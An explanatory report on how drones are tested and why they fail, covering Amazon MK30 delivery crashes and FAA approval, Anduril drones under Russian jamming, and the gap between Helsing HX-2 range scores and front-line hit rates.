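A single cause can also affect a whole fleet. The two drones in Oregon crashed within minutes of each other because they had the same software fault. An operator who loses one drone for an unknown reason should therefore assume that the others may be at risk.

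### How the FAA approves a delivery drone

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a drone may carry goods for customers. The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot ground a fleet.

In October 2025, Amazon was flying the MK30 drone under Part 135, the rules for charter and other small commercial carriers, and FAA exemption 18601E, which allowed it to operate outside certain rules if it met other conditions. Amazon's operations specifications set out which aircraft it could use, where and how. The MK30 did not follow the normal path for a new airliner, which requires a type certificate, a formal approval of the design.

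Part of the evidence comes from durability and reliability flights, in which a company flies the drone repeatedly to show that it can do its job without dangerous failures. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2022) covers such flights at Pendleton with an earlier model. For the MK27-2, the FAA's certification criteria required the flights to cover the conditions of intended use, including weather and darkness. The criteria also required that no failure lead to a loss of control or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area.

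The FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (August 2025) considered whether MK30 testing and training at Pendleton needed further environmental study. Like the 2022 document, it is an environmental review, so it does not show that the drone is reliable.

Some software changes also need the FAA's approval. During the January pause, Amazon told Chain Store Age that deliveries would resume once its updates were "completed and approved by the FAA". The agency approved the updates, which included changes to the altitude-sensing system, on 12 March 2025, and deliveries resumed in April.

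For aircraft with a type certificate, US rules treat a change as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, weight, strength or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. Any other change is major and needs more evidence. This is a sensible standard for drones too, but engineers must apply it before they know all the effects of a change. An adjustment to a sensor's sensitivity can look minor until someone traces its connection to the motors. A safer rule would require new tests whenever a change affects any information the software uses to stop the motors, even if the change looks small.

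### The crane that went up after the morning check

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The crane was there for roof work, about 1.25 miles from Amazon's base. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that reproduces the investigators' records, shows that the first drone was flying level at about 200 feet when its data ended, 150 feet west of the crane.

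| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew checks the area and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane operator raises the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits it |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the base |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits it |

Amazon's crews checked the rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane raised at eight could stand in a drone's path for about four hours before the next check. The crane was on the site during the morning check, but the operator had not yet raised it. A crew looking only for obstructions at flying height would have had no reason to report it.

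The drones' onboard obstacle-avoidance system was supposed to cover such gaps, but it prevented neither collision. The weather was calm, with 10 miles of visibility. The NTSB's factual report does not give a probable cause, so it is unclear whether the system failed to detect the crane or detected it too late.

The second drone left the base seven minutes after the first one's data ended. A rule that grounded all flights on a route after an unexplained loss of contact could have prevented the second collision, even if nobody yet knew about the crane.

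Amazon paused deliveries in Arizona the next day and planned to resume them the day after that. It told Reuters it had completed an internal review (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) questioned whether such a quick restart left time for a thorough safety review. Two days may be enough to change the ground checks but is very little time to find, correct and retest a fault in obstacle detection.

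### Cables and an apartment building

On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an overhead internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden. The collision damaged its propellers, and the drone made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which it looks for a clear spot and lands at once. Nobody was hurt. The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB decided the accident was too minor to investigate.

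The emergency landing worked better in Waco than in a test at Pendleton nine months earlier, in February 2025. Amazon's staff had put a cart in the delivery area and flown another drone above an MK30 to make it descend. The MK30 hit the cart, came to rest beside it, unexpectedly took off again and crashed, according to the NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025). The NTSB attributed the accident to the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle.

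In early February 2026, another MK30 crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas (Daleo, *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas*). Then, on 20 November, an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo to a home in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and crashed as it left (Jackson and Cooper, *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo*, 2026). According to the FAA's preliminary notice, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026), the drone hit a fibre-optic cable and a garage and became entangled in power lines during take-off. The FAA was still investigating the crane, Waco and Richardson accidents at the time.

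In the Waco and Huntington Woods accidents, which happened a year apart, the drone hit a thin cable while leaving a customer's home. Cables are hard for any camera to detect. In an image 720 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, a cable 1 cm thick is less than one pixel wide beyond 3.6 metres. The MK30's cameras may well be sharper, but two similar accidents are a good reason to test take-offs near cables specifically.

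Ordinary test flights would rarely reveal such a problem. Amazon says it delivered "hundreds of thousands" of packages in 2026. If that means 200,000 flights, the two crashes described here amount to one per 100,000 flights, not counting any that went unreported. At that rate, 3,000 test flights under the same conditions would have only about a 3% chance of producing even one crash. Testers are much more likely to find the problem if they create the hazard on purpose, as Amazon did with the cart, and hang cables of different thicknesses above a mock garden.

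The accidents have become part of the debate over Part 108, a rule the FAA is preparing that would greatly expand commercial drone flights and rely more on automatic obstacle avoidance than on human observers. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argues that two drones hitting the same crane points to "a systemic problem". The concern is reasonable, because the same route and the same gap in the checks put both drones at risk. But human observers might not have prevented the collisions, since Amazon's ground crew had checked the area that morning and found nothing in the way.

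## Ghost and Altius drones under Russian jamming

Unlike the obstacles that Amazon's drones hit, the disruption that two drones faced in Ukraine was deliberate. Both are made by Anduril, the company behind the YFQ-44A. Ghost is a reconnaissance drone that looks like a miniature helicopter. Altius has wings and can carry sensors or a warhead. With a warhead, it is a loitering munition, a drone that flies to an area, finds a target and destroys itself in striking it. Both drones struggled against Russian electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of radio links and satellite navigation.

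### What happened in Ukraine

Anduril sent about 40 Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the full-scale war, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* (November 2025). Four people familiar with the matter said the first model had trouble withstanding Russian electronic warfare, which frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. A source with direct knowledge said the company had misjudged how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans.

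About 100 Altius drones followed in 2023. They lost their communication links, missed their targets and malfunctioned often, and Ukraine's security service, the SSU, stopped using them in 2024. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), attributes the failures to Russian jamming.

Much of Reuters' account rests on anonymous sources, and Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment. But in a blog post quoted by Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril concedes that both drones struggled early in the war, when jamming left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15%. The company does not explain what counts as an attempt in these rates. If each launch counts as one, a unit would need seven to ten drones per hit. The rates describe drones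 in general rather than Altius specifically, and they do not apply to Ghost because it does not attack targets.

Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, told Reuters that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the start. This is a fair point, since Jajcay's team also lost many sorties to jamming, but it is a weaker answer to the SSU's decision, which came two years into the war.

Prior also said that an updated model, Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023 and proved that the company had dealt with the earlier problems. *DSEI 2023* (Torp Petersen and Parakala, 2023) describes Ghost X as designed to work without GPS. According to Anduril, it later met new performance standards in Ukraine and in US government jamming tests. An improvement is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell how large it was without loss rates for both models.

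Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy had expressed satisfaction with the Altius drones it received in 2025 for the Black Sea. The SSU and the navy could both be right, since they may have flown different versions against different jammers.

### Crashes without a jammer

The same news reports covered several failures in tests and exercises in 2025. In January, a Ghost X spun out of control and crash-landed near soldiers during a US Army exercise at Hohenfels in Germany. Anduril attributed that crash to a rotor problem, which it says it fixed. In November, an Air Force plane released an Altius over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet (2.4 km) into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test. In another Altius trial, a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The team stopped, corrected the fault and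 flew the drone two days later.

Neither Reuters nor Anduril links any of these failures to jamming. Like the YFQ-42A's autopilot error, they are faults that a test range can expose before anyone depends on the aircraft. Anduril's argument that crashes are part of testing is therefore convincing for these failures, but less so for those in Ukraine, where soldiers needed the drones for real missions.

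Prior called the incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed. Anduril says one US brigade flew Ghost X on nearly 400 sorties, for more than 200 hours in total. That is useful evidence of mechanical reliability if crashes were few, but it is evidence of resistance to jamming only if the drones were being jammed. In Semafor's *Anduril CEO*, Brian Schimpf, the company's chief executive, said of the bad press, "This is what happens when you disrupt an industry," but the drones crashed whether or not competitors spread the stories.

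### How jamming takes away a drone's position

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out with little power. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, which gives

$$\frac{J}{S}=\frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2$$

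Here $J/S$ is the strength of the jamming relative to the wanted signal at the drone. $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the effective powers of the jammer and the wanted transmitter, and $d_J$ and $d_S$ are their distances from the drone. A GPS satellite sends the equivalent of about 500 watts from about 20,000 km away. The signal from a 10-watt jammer 10 km from the drone would arrive 80,000 times as strong. Receivers can pick a satellite's coded signal out of much stronger noise, but an ordinary receiver usually fails well before jamming reaches that level.

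Losing the signal is easy to detect, but an enemy can also spoof the receiver by transmitting imitation satellite signals that make it calculate a false position. If the false position is 500 metres east of the true one, the autopilot will fly the drone 500 metres too far west. Software can reject a sudden jump that does not fit the drone's measured motion. A false position that drifts from the true one at 1 metre per second is harder to catch, and after ten minutes the error is 600 metres.

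Without satellites, the drone can fall back on inertial navigation. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure its motion, and software adds up the measurements to estimate how far it has travelled. Small errors add up too. For a constant accelerometer error $b$ and a constant gyroscope error $\omega$, the position error after time $t$ is approximately

$$\Delta x\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2+\tfrac{1}{6}\,g\,\omega\,t^3$$

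where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. The second term arises because the gyroscope error slowly tilts the drone's estimate of which way is down, so the software mistakes part of gravity for sideways acceleration. The table uses invented but realistic errors for small sensors, 0.01 metres per second squared and 10 degrees per hour.

| Time without satellites | Error from the accelerometer | Error from the gyroscope |
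|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m | 0.1 m |
| 1 minute | 18 m | 17 m |
| 5 minutes | 450 m | 2,140 m |

Real drones do better than this by also using a compass, a pressure sensor and, on winged aircraft, an airspeed sensor. But an airspeed sensor measures motion through the air, so an error of 1 metre per second in the estimated wind still puts the estimated position off by 300 metres after five minutes. A drone can cross a short jammed strip this way, but on a reconnaissance flight that stays over the jammed area for half an hour, the same wind error would grow to 1.8 kilometres in position.

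### The lost link and what the drone does next

The same formula applies to the operator's radio link. As the drone flies towards the enemy, $d_S$ grows and $d_J$ shrinks. At 10 km from its operator and 2 km from a jammer of equal power, the drone receives the jammer's signal 25 times as strongly as the operator's. The jammer can block commands by interfering with reception at the drone, but to cut off the video it has to overpower the drone's signal at the operator's receiver, which is usually further from the jammer.

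Terrain complicates this, and may be part of what Anduril misjudged, though Reuters' source gave no details. A hill between the drone and its operator blocks the link. Climbing restores the link but exposes the drone to more jammers, while flying low behind a ridge shields it from jammers but often blocks the link too. This trade-off does not arise on a test range with clear lines of sight in every direction. Terrain also makes position errors more dangerous, because a route that clears a hill by 100 metres may not clear it when the drone is half a kilometre off course.

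When the link fails, the autopilot starts a preprogrammed fallback. It may hover and wait, land, continue the mission or fly home. Each is sensible after some failures and harmful after others. Flying home requires an accurate position, so a spoofed drone may head for the wrong place. Hovering inside the jammed area drains the battery. Landing near the front can hand the drone to the enemy.

The worst case is when a drone loses its position and its link to the operator at the same time, a common-cause failure like those that defeat backup sensors on delivery drones. With the link working, the operator could correct a wrong position, and with a correct position, the drone could return on its own. A drone can therefore pass a test that jams the link one day and satellite navigation the next, but fail when both are jammed at once.

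Radio interference can trigger a drone's fail-safe even when no enemy is jamming it. On 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones were performing a light show over Sydney's Darling Harbour when 83 fell into the water and six came down on land, injuring nobody (Cove, 2026, *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*). The operator, Skymagic, blamed outside interference, and *Onlookers run for cover as drones nosedive into Sydney Harbour* (Stevens, 2026) reports that it cited a change in radio frequency. Skymagic told LBC (2026) that some drones began fail-safe landings because of "compromised positional accuracy". This is still only the operator's account, which Australia's transport investigator, the ATSB (2026), set out to check against video and flight data. Landing at once is reasonable over water, where it sacrifices the drones to protect the crowd, but six drones still reached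 a bridge and other places where people could have been standing. Two robotics researchers argue in Aerospace Testing International that industry and regulators focus far more on preventing failures than on what an aircraft does after one.

### Why test ranges rarely reproduce jamming

A jammer affects every receiver in range, including those outside the test. By the formula above, an airliner 90 km from a 10-watt jammer would receive its signal about 1,000 times as strongly as a GPS satellite's, although the aircraft's body would block some of it. Countries therefore restrict jamming in peacetime, even for testing drones that will face it in war.

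Defense News' *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025) describes the obstacles to testing drones under jamming in the United States. Disrupting GPS or communications for a test requires approval under rules set by the Pentagon, the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Many military ranges have no jamming equipment, and those that do must limit the effects on nearby towns and airliners. The best-equipped ranges, such as White Sands in New Mexico, are so busy with large programmes that small companies struggle to get a slot.

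The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, spent about a year looking for a site for one such trial. It wanted to hold the trial in Ukraine but could not get approval. In late June 2025 it took five companies with drones and radios to a remote range near Fort Wainwright in Alaska. Most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory before.

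The jammers were also a problem because much of the Army unit's equipment was more than 20 years old and dated from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It did little against the drones' control links, so the testers shifted to jamming satellite navigation. Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025) reports that a drone from AV, formerly AeroVironment, still repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill. Another, from Dragoon, flew past its target and burned after impact. Both companies' drones got closer to their targets by the end of the four days.

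These results raise concerns about the drones, but they are little help in predicting how a drone that passed would perform against newer Russian jammers. Trent Emeneker, who ran the trial for DIU, said it was too early to separate the effects of jamming from those of software bugs. Flying the same drone over the same course repeatedly, with the jammer on or off in random order, would help separate them.

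The law has since become a little clearer. Section 333 of the US Communications Act forbids wilful interference with licensed or government radio communications. The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act* (July 2026) explains when a private company can jam drones without violating it. The company needs an experimental authorisation, must itself operate the jammer and the equipment it jams, and must not cause harmful interference to other licensed or government stations. The test must be for equipment intended for federal, state or local authorities, and it can also check whether a drone withstands jamming.

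The ruling does not cover jamming of satellite navigation, which caused much of the trouble in Ukraine. The FCC argues that when a company jams its own link, the energy is not "unwanted" and so is not interference. That reasoning would be hard to extend to GPS, because no company controls the satellites or everyone else's receivers.

Developers can do some of this testing without transmitting anything. They can feed false satellite signals into a receiver through a cable, test the drone in a shielded room, or have software replace the position data during a real flight. The last method resembles the virtual gates that Hildebrandt and Elbaum added to real camera images. Replacing the position data can reveal a bad fallback, such as flying home to a false location, but it bypasses the antenna and the receiver, so it cannot show how much jamming they will tolerate.

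### Antennas, radios and cameras

A receiver can resist jamming by combining signals from an antenna with several elements. This nearly eliminates its sensitivity in the direction of a jammer while still letting it receive satellite signals. An array with $N$ elements can in principle cancel up to $N-1$ jammers in different directions, so going from eight elements to 16 raises the limit from seven to 15. Russia is fitting larger antennas to its Shahed long-range attack drones, and *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded drone. The larger antennas help, but the defender can respond by building more jammers.

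A control link can also change frequency many times a second in a pattern known only to the two radios. If it uses 50 channels and the jammer covers ten, the jammer spoils about a fifth of the messages, and software can often make up for the loss. A jammer that covers all 50 puts only a fiftieth of its power into each. By the formula, it must be about seven times closer to have the same effect as a jammer that puts all its power into one channel. An enemy can still use a stronger jammer or place one nearer the drone's route. Satellite navigation cannot change frequency this way because satellites transmit on fixed, published frequencies.

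New radios can also fail for ordinary reasons. In the Alaska trial, some worked, some looked promising and some were not ready, according to Defense Daily's *Electronic Warfare Testing Demonstrating Warfighters Need Options For Drone Communications*. The official in charge concluded that soldiers need several options for communicating with drones.

Visual navigation works without satellites, either by tracking features on the ground from one camera image to the next or by matching the images to a stored map. The first method drifts, and an error of 1% of the distance flown would put a drone 1 km off after 100 km. The second method corrects the drift as long as the ground still looks like the map. Snow, darkness, low cloud and open water can make both methods fail, and heavy shelling can make a map out of date. AV's drone in Alaska did not depend on satellites for navigation and still failed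 to find its target, although navigation may not have been the cause.

Onboard terminal guidance, such as the TFL-1's, helps only at the end of an attack. An Altius 700M, with an advertised range of 160 km, must first reach the target area.

### Fibre-optic cable

Some drones unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which replaces the radio link and carries commands out and video back. The pilot steers by the video, so does not need satellite navigation either. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, dates the first large-scale use of these drones to August 2024, in response to Ukraine's incursion into the Russian region of Kursk.

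They now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The figure covers only one force and does not show how often the drones hit their targets. But units at the front have strong reasons to abandon equipment that fails, so such a large shift is good evidence that radio links had become unreliable.

Short supply has limited the change. In January 2026, an officer in the Guard's Khartiia unit told Ukrainska Pravda for *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) that direct state deliveries met at most about a third of units' demand for these drones. Deliveries then rose to nearly three times the monthly rate of 2025. The army received 374,000 through state contracts in 2025 and more than 92% as many in under four months of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic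 drone total to Front* (2026). Sharp increases in component prices had put contracts at risk, so the ministry changed the terms to allow for such increases.

The cable also snags and restricts turns, as Jajcay found, and the drone has to carry the whole spool. Used cable stays on the ground. In Ukrinform's *NG chief Pivnenko on enemy fiber-optic drones*, National Guard commander Oleksandr Pivnenko compared it to a spider's web over the trees and fields of the front line.

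Cable suits short, piloted attacks, but it would be of little use to an Altius 600M, which can fly up to 440 km, or to a Ghost circling to watch an area. For short flights, Ukrainian units have dealt with jamming largely by keeping a person in control. Long-range drones don't have that option and still depend on antennas, cameras and onboard software that peacetime ranges can only partly test.

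## HX-2 and Virtus strike drones: range scores and front-line results

Outsiders have both test-range and combat results for the HX-2, a loitering munition made by the Munich company Helsing. For most drones, they have only one or the other. In October 2025 the HX-2 reportedly hit its target on all 17 launches at a German army range. A Ukrainian document that became public about three months later recorded five hits in 14 front-line deployments.

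The HX-2 weighs 12 kg, takes off from a catapult and can fly up to 100 km. Its software can find targets in the camera image, and once the pilot has confirmed one, the drone flies the rest of the attack itself. Germany is buying it alongside the Virtus, made by the Berlin company Stark. The Virtus missed in all four reported attempts in October 2025, but two months later the head of the German armed forces put its hit probability at over 90%.

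### Eight results for one drone

Few of the HX-2's results come from published test reports. Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* describes leaked results from a secret trial at Munster and a public statement by General Carsten Breuer, the head of the German armed forces. Kyiv Post summarises Bloomberg's account of a German defence ministry presentation. ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026) reproduces the POLITICO article that reported the 14 deployments. IMI (2026), a German institute critical of the purchase, quotes the newspaper WELT on one front-line unit.

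The newer figures are more favourable, but several come from people with a stake in the drone's success. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*, relays results from a US Army exercise. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* summarises a Ukrainian state-owned outlet's video about soldiers who use the drone. Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, quotes Helsing on a trial in Portugal.

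| Date | Setting | Result | What counts as an attempt | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Range, Munster | 17 of 17 hit | Launch | 80–100% | Kohanets and Frolova |
| November 2025 | Front-line tests, 14th Regiment | About 25% able to launch | Drone tested, number unknown | – | Kyiv Post |
| December 2025 | German army tests | Over 90% | Unclear, number unknown | – | Kohanets and Frolova |
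| Early 2026 (reported) | Front line | 5 of 14 hit | Deployment | 13–65% | ECCI |
| January 2026 (reported) | Front line, one unit | About 40% hit or nearly hit | Mission, number unknown | – | IMI |
| June 2026 (reported) | US exercise, Lithuania | 15 of 17 hit | Drone | 64–99% | Litnarovych |
| October 2026 | Trial, Portugal | 100% | Strike, number unknown | – | Rozouvan |
| Undated | Front line, 59th Brigade | About 80% hit | Launch, number unknown | – | DraftIDF |

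Even the location of the best result, Helsing's 17 hits, is uncertain. The Jerusalem Post mentions the hits in a passage about a British Army exercise in Kenya, while Kohanets and Frolova place them at Munster.

### How far apart the scores are

A hit rate from 14 or 17 attempts is imprecise. The 3/*n* rule gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, so it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The intervals in the table have two ends and allow 2.5% at each. If $k$ of $n$ attempts succeed, the lower end $p_L$ and the upper end $p_U$ satisfy

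$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

In the first equation, $p_L$ is the true hit rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. The second equation gives the upper limit in the same way, using results at least as bad. For 17 hits in 17 launches, the first equation reduces to $p_L^{17}=0.025$, so $p_L$ is about 80%. The upper limit is 100%.

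The intervals for Munster and the front do not overlap. Together, the two sets contain 31 attempts and nine misses, all of them at the front. If a miss had been equally likely in both places, the chance of all nine falling among the 14 front-line deployments would have been

$$\binom{14}{9}\Big/\binom{31}{9}\approx\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Helsing told POLITICO that only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front, too few for reliable conclusions. Fourteen deployments are indeed too few to distinguish a hit rate of 20% from one of 60%. But they are enough to rule out a rate close to the range scores, if both sides counted in the same way. A drone with a true hit rate of 90% would hit five times or fewer in 14 attempts only about once in 800,000 series. Helsing's objection also applies to the Munster result, which has only three more attempts.

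### Different attempts, different hits

The 17 launches took place in one trial, and the 14 deployments may have shared a crew, a catapult or a spell of bad weather. The attempts were therefore probably not independent, so both intervals should be wider.

The two sides may also have counted attempts differently. At Munster, each launch counted as an attempt, but the reports do not specify whether a front-line "deployment" includes drones that never left the catapult. This could greatly change the result. If only 25% of the drones could launch, at most 25% could hit anything, so the 36% hit rate must come from different drones or a different way of counting.

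If instead all 14 deployments were successful launches and the launch rate really was 25%, the crews would have needed about 56 attempts, and only 9% of those attempts would have ended in a hit. The two documents may also cover different drones or different weeks. In any case, the 25% is weak evidence without the number of drones behind it, since one launch in four tries would give the same percentage.

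The definition of a hit also varies. WELT's 40% includes near-hits, while the Lithuanian figures list two near-misses separately. An explosion a few metres away may destroy a lorry but leave a tank able to fight. According to a Süddeutsche Zeitung report quoted by IMI, the drones in the October tests carried no live warheads, so a hit meant only that the drone reached its target.

The drones sent to Ukraine may have differed from those tested on the range. According to the November presentation, the models for Ukraine lacked the AI components for terminal guidance, guidance on the way to the target and finding targets in the camera image. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports only that some planned functions were missing. According to Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine*, officials and company representatives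 argue that the 14 deployments used an earlier configuration.

If that is true, part of the gap between range scores and front-line results arose because the drones tested on the range were more complete than the ones soldiers received. That would be a good reason to expect better results from later versions. But the range scores would not have helped soldiers decide how many of their less complete drones to send.

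### Why several good stages can make a poor mission

A strike drone can fail long before it reaches its target. It has to launch, keep its link to the pilot, navigate to the area, find the target and hit it:

$$P_{\text{mission}}=P_{\text{launch}}\times P_{\text{link}}\times P_{\text{navigation}}\times P_{\text{acquisition}}\times P_{\text{hit}}$$

Each factor is the share of drones that complete a stage, out of those that reached it. If each of the five stages succeeds 90% of the time, the mission succeeds only 59% of the time. To reach 90% overall, each stage needs a success rate of about 98%. Five stages at about 81% each would produce the 36% in the Ukrainian document, so the HX-2 could have missed nearly two times in three without doing very badly at any one stage.

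By this formula, repairs would help most at the stage where the largest share of drones fails. If a quarter of the drones launch, raising the launch rate to 90% multiplies the number of hits by 3.6, while raising the accuracy of the final attack from 90% to 100% increases it by only a ninth.

However, multiplying success rates from separate tests of each stage can underestimate the overall success rate when failures share a cause. Suppose jamming affects a fifth of missions and always defeats both the link and navigation. Each stage would succeed in 80% of its own tests, and the product would be 64%. But the same missions would fail at both stages, so 80% would get through. Shared causes have the opposite effect on backup sensors, making them less useful than they appear, as with Amazon's drones.

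DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a Ukrainian crew's test mission near Pokrovsk in March 2026. The crew had chosen the day because wind, rain and cloud were forecast. The motor failed to start at first, and the drone had trouble connecting to the ground station. It eventually took off, but the sky had clouded over, the pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew had to abort the test.

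The crew hit a truck on its next deployment, in better weather. The crew's hit rate was therefore 50% per deployment, or 100% counting only drones that reached a target.

### Catapults, cameras and cloud

The reported causes of failure affect almost every stage. Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarises findings by the newspaper WELT and by Bloomberg, reports that three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the failed launches on mechanical problems with the catapult. These problems would be among the easier ones to fix, because improving the catapult requires no change to the drone's software.

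WELT reported that a Ukrainian document listed dozens of defects besides the catapult problem, including a broken rudder and "abnormal" behaviour on board. Helsing's own staff then accompanied the unit to the front, but several drones still crashed right after launch, so inexperienced crews are unlikely to explain all the failures.

Defence24 reports that the drone had a fixed camera without zoom, so pilots had to fly dangerously close to identify anything. At 220 km/h the drone covers about 61 metres a second, so a pilot who can recognise a truck only within 300 metres has about five seconds before the drone reaches it. A fourfold zoom would extend the recognition distance to 1,200 metres and the time to about 20 seconds.

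A range test can hide this limitation. If the crew knows the position of a single truck in an open field, the pilot hardly needs to identify it. At the front, the truck may stand under trees beside a wreck, and the pilot has to decide which of the two to attack. The commander near Pokrovsk told DW that the HX-2 could find targets by itself but could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed.

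The HX-2 navigates by camera when satellite signals are unavailable, so low cloud could hide the landmarks it needs. DW does not report whether cloud caused the navigation trouble near Pokrovsk, but the crew attributed the drone's later hit to better weather.

### How much was jamming?

The sources disagree about how many failures Russian jamming caused. POLITICO reports that most had technical causes, such as unstable video, rather than Russian countermeasures. Defence24's introduction attributes the same 36% hit rate to jamming, but the article then lists the video and camera problems. Kutielieva and Balachuk's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* cites three people who told Bloomberg that jamming near the front cut the links between Helsing's drones and their operators.

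WELT's breakdown does not settle the question either, because its categories mix enemy action with faults in the drone:

| Outcome in one unit | Share |
|---|---|
| Hit or near-hit | About 40% |
| Crashed at launch, or lost in flight to jamming or technical defects | Almost 20% |
| Shot down, or failed because of faulty target tracking | About 15% |
| Not explained | About 25% |

From these figures, Russian forces could be responsible for very few of the losses or for most of them.

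A weak radio or a strong jammer could cause the unstable video, and the pilot would see much the same thing on the screen either way. Crews could tell the two apart by recording the radio signals around the ground station during each flight. The cause matters because a radio repair should last, but a fix for jamming may stop working when the enemy changes its jammers.

More recent tests have included jamming. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, said users in Lithuania had told him that the HX-2 could find and track targets and "fly even under jamming". In Portugal, according to Helsing, the drone hit moving targets while satellite navigation was jammed all the way to the target. The results are encouraging, but the Portuguese trial, as Helsing describes it, may not have included jamming of the link to the pilot.

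DW reported that the commander near Pokrovsk considered the HX-2, like most drones, vulnerable to electronic warfare. Helsing told DW that it was adapting the drone to constantly changing Russian measures.

### Helsing's denials and the later front-line claims

Helsing rejected much of the criticism. It said it was unaware of the November presentation and denied that the HX-2 had a high failure rate at take-off. A defence ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's leadership had not reviewed or approved the presentation. The presentation therefore carries less weight as an official judgement, though its figures could still be right.

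In a January statement, Helsing (2026) claimed hit rates at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. It also said that the unit that had tested the HX-2 at the front wanted over 1,000 more. Such a request would be good evidence that the soldiers saw potential in the drone, since soldiers rarely ask for equipment they consider useless. It would be weaker evidence of a high hit rate, particularly because Germany pays for the drones and the unit does not have to choose between them and cheaper ones.

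Soldiers of the 59th Brigade reported a much better result, saying that about 80% of the drones they launched hit their targets. If the true hit rate were 80%, a series of 14 launches would produce five or fewer hits only about once in 2,600 times. So if both reports are accurate and give hits per launch, something must have changed, such as the drone, the crew's skill or the choice of targets. But the brigade's figure comes without the number of launches, and a crew that agrees to be filmed has probably had good results with the drone.

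Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, also did badly at first but later improved. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant in the unit that DW visited, said the company had responded to soldiers' complaints and that the HF-1 had since hit more than 50% of its targets near Pokrovsk. However, about 40% of the HF-1s delivered to Ukraine were still in storage, according to the November presentation.

The number of HX-2 flights is also disputed. In DW's July 2026 report, Helsing said the drones had "not flown in sufficient numbers at the front" for a fundamental assessment. In October, an industry source told Janes that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025. The source referred to "our end-users", so it probably had a commercial interest. 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026) reports that analysts at Defense Express warned the claim was hard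 to check independently.

Both statements could be true if most of the missions took place after Helsing answered DW. But thousands of missions would remove the objection that the sample is too small. With 1,000 missions and a 50% hit rate, the 95% interval would run from about 47% to 53%. Helsing did not answer when DW asked in late April for the drone's current hit rate.

### Virtus, from four misses to over 90%

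The Virtus takes off vertically without a catapult and can return to its operator if it finds no target. In October 2025 it did badly in two trials within days of each other. It missed twice at a German army evaluation. According to The Jerusalem Post, one drone veered off course and its battery caught fire before the wreckage fell into a wood. DroneXL reports that a drone missed by more than 150 metres.

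The other trial was Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* reports that Stark brought four drones, launched two and missed with both. Participants worked in 35-degree heat and torrential rain.

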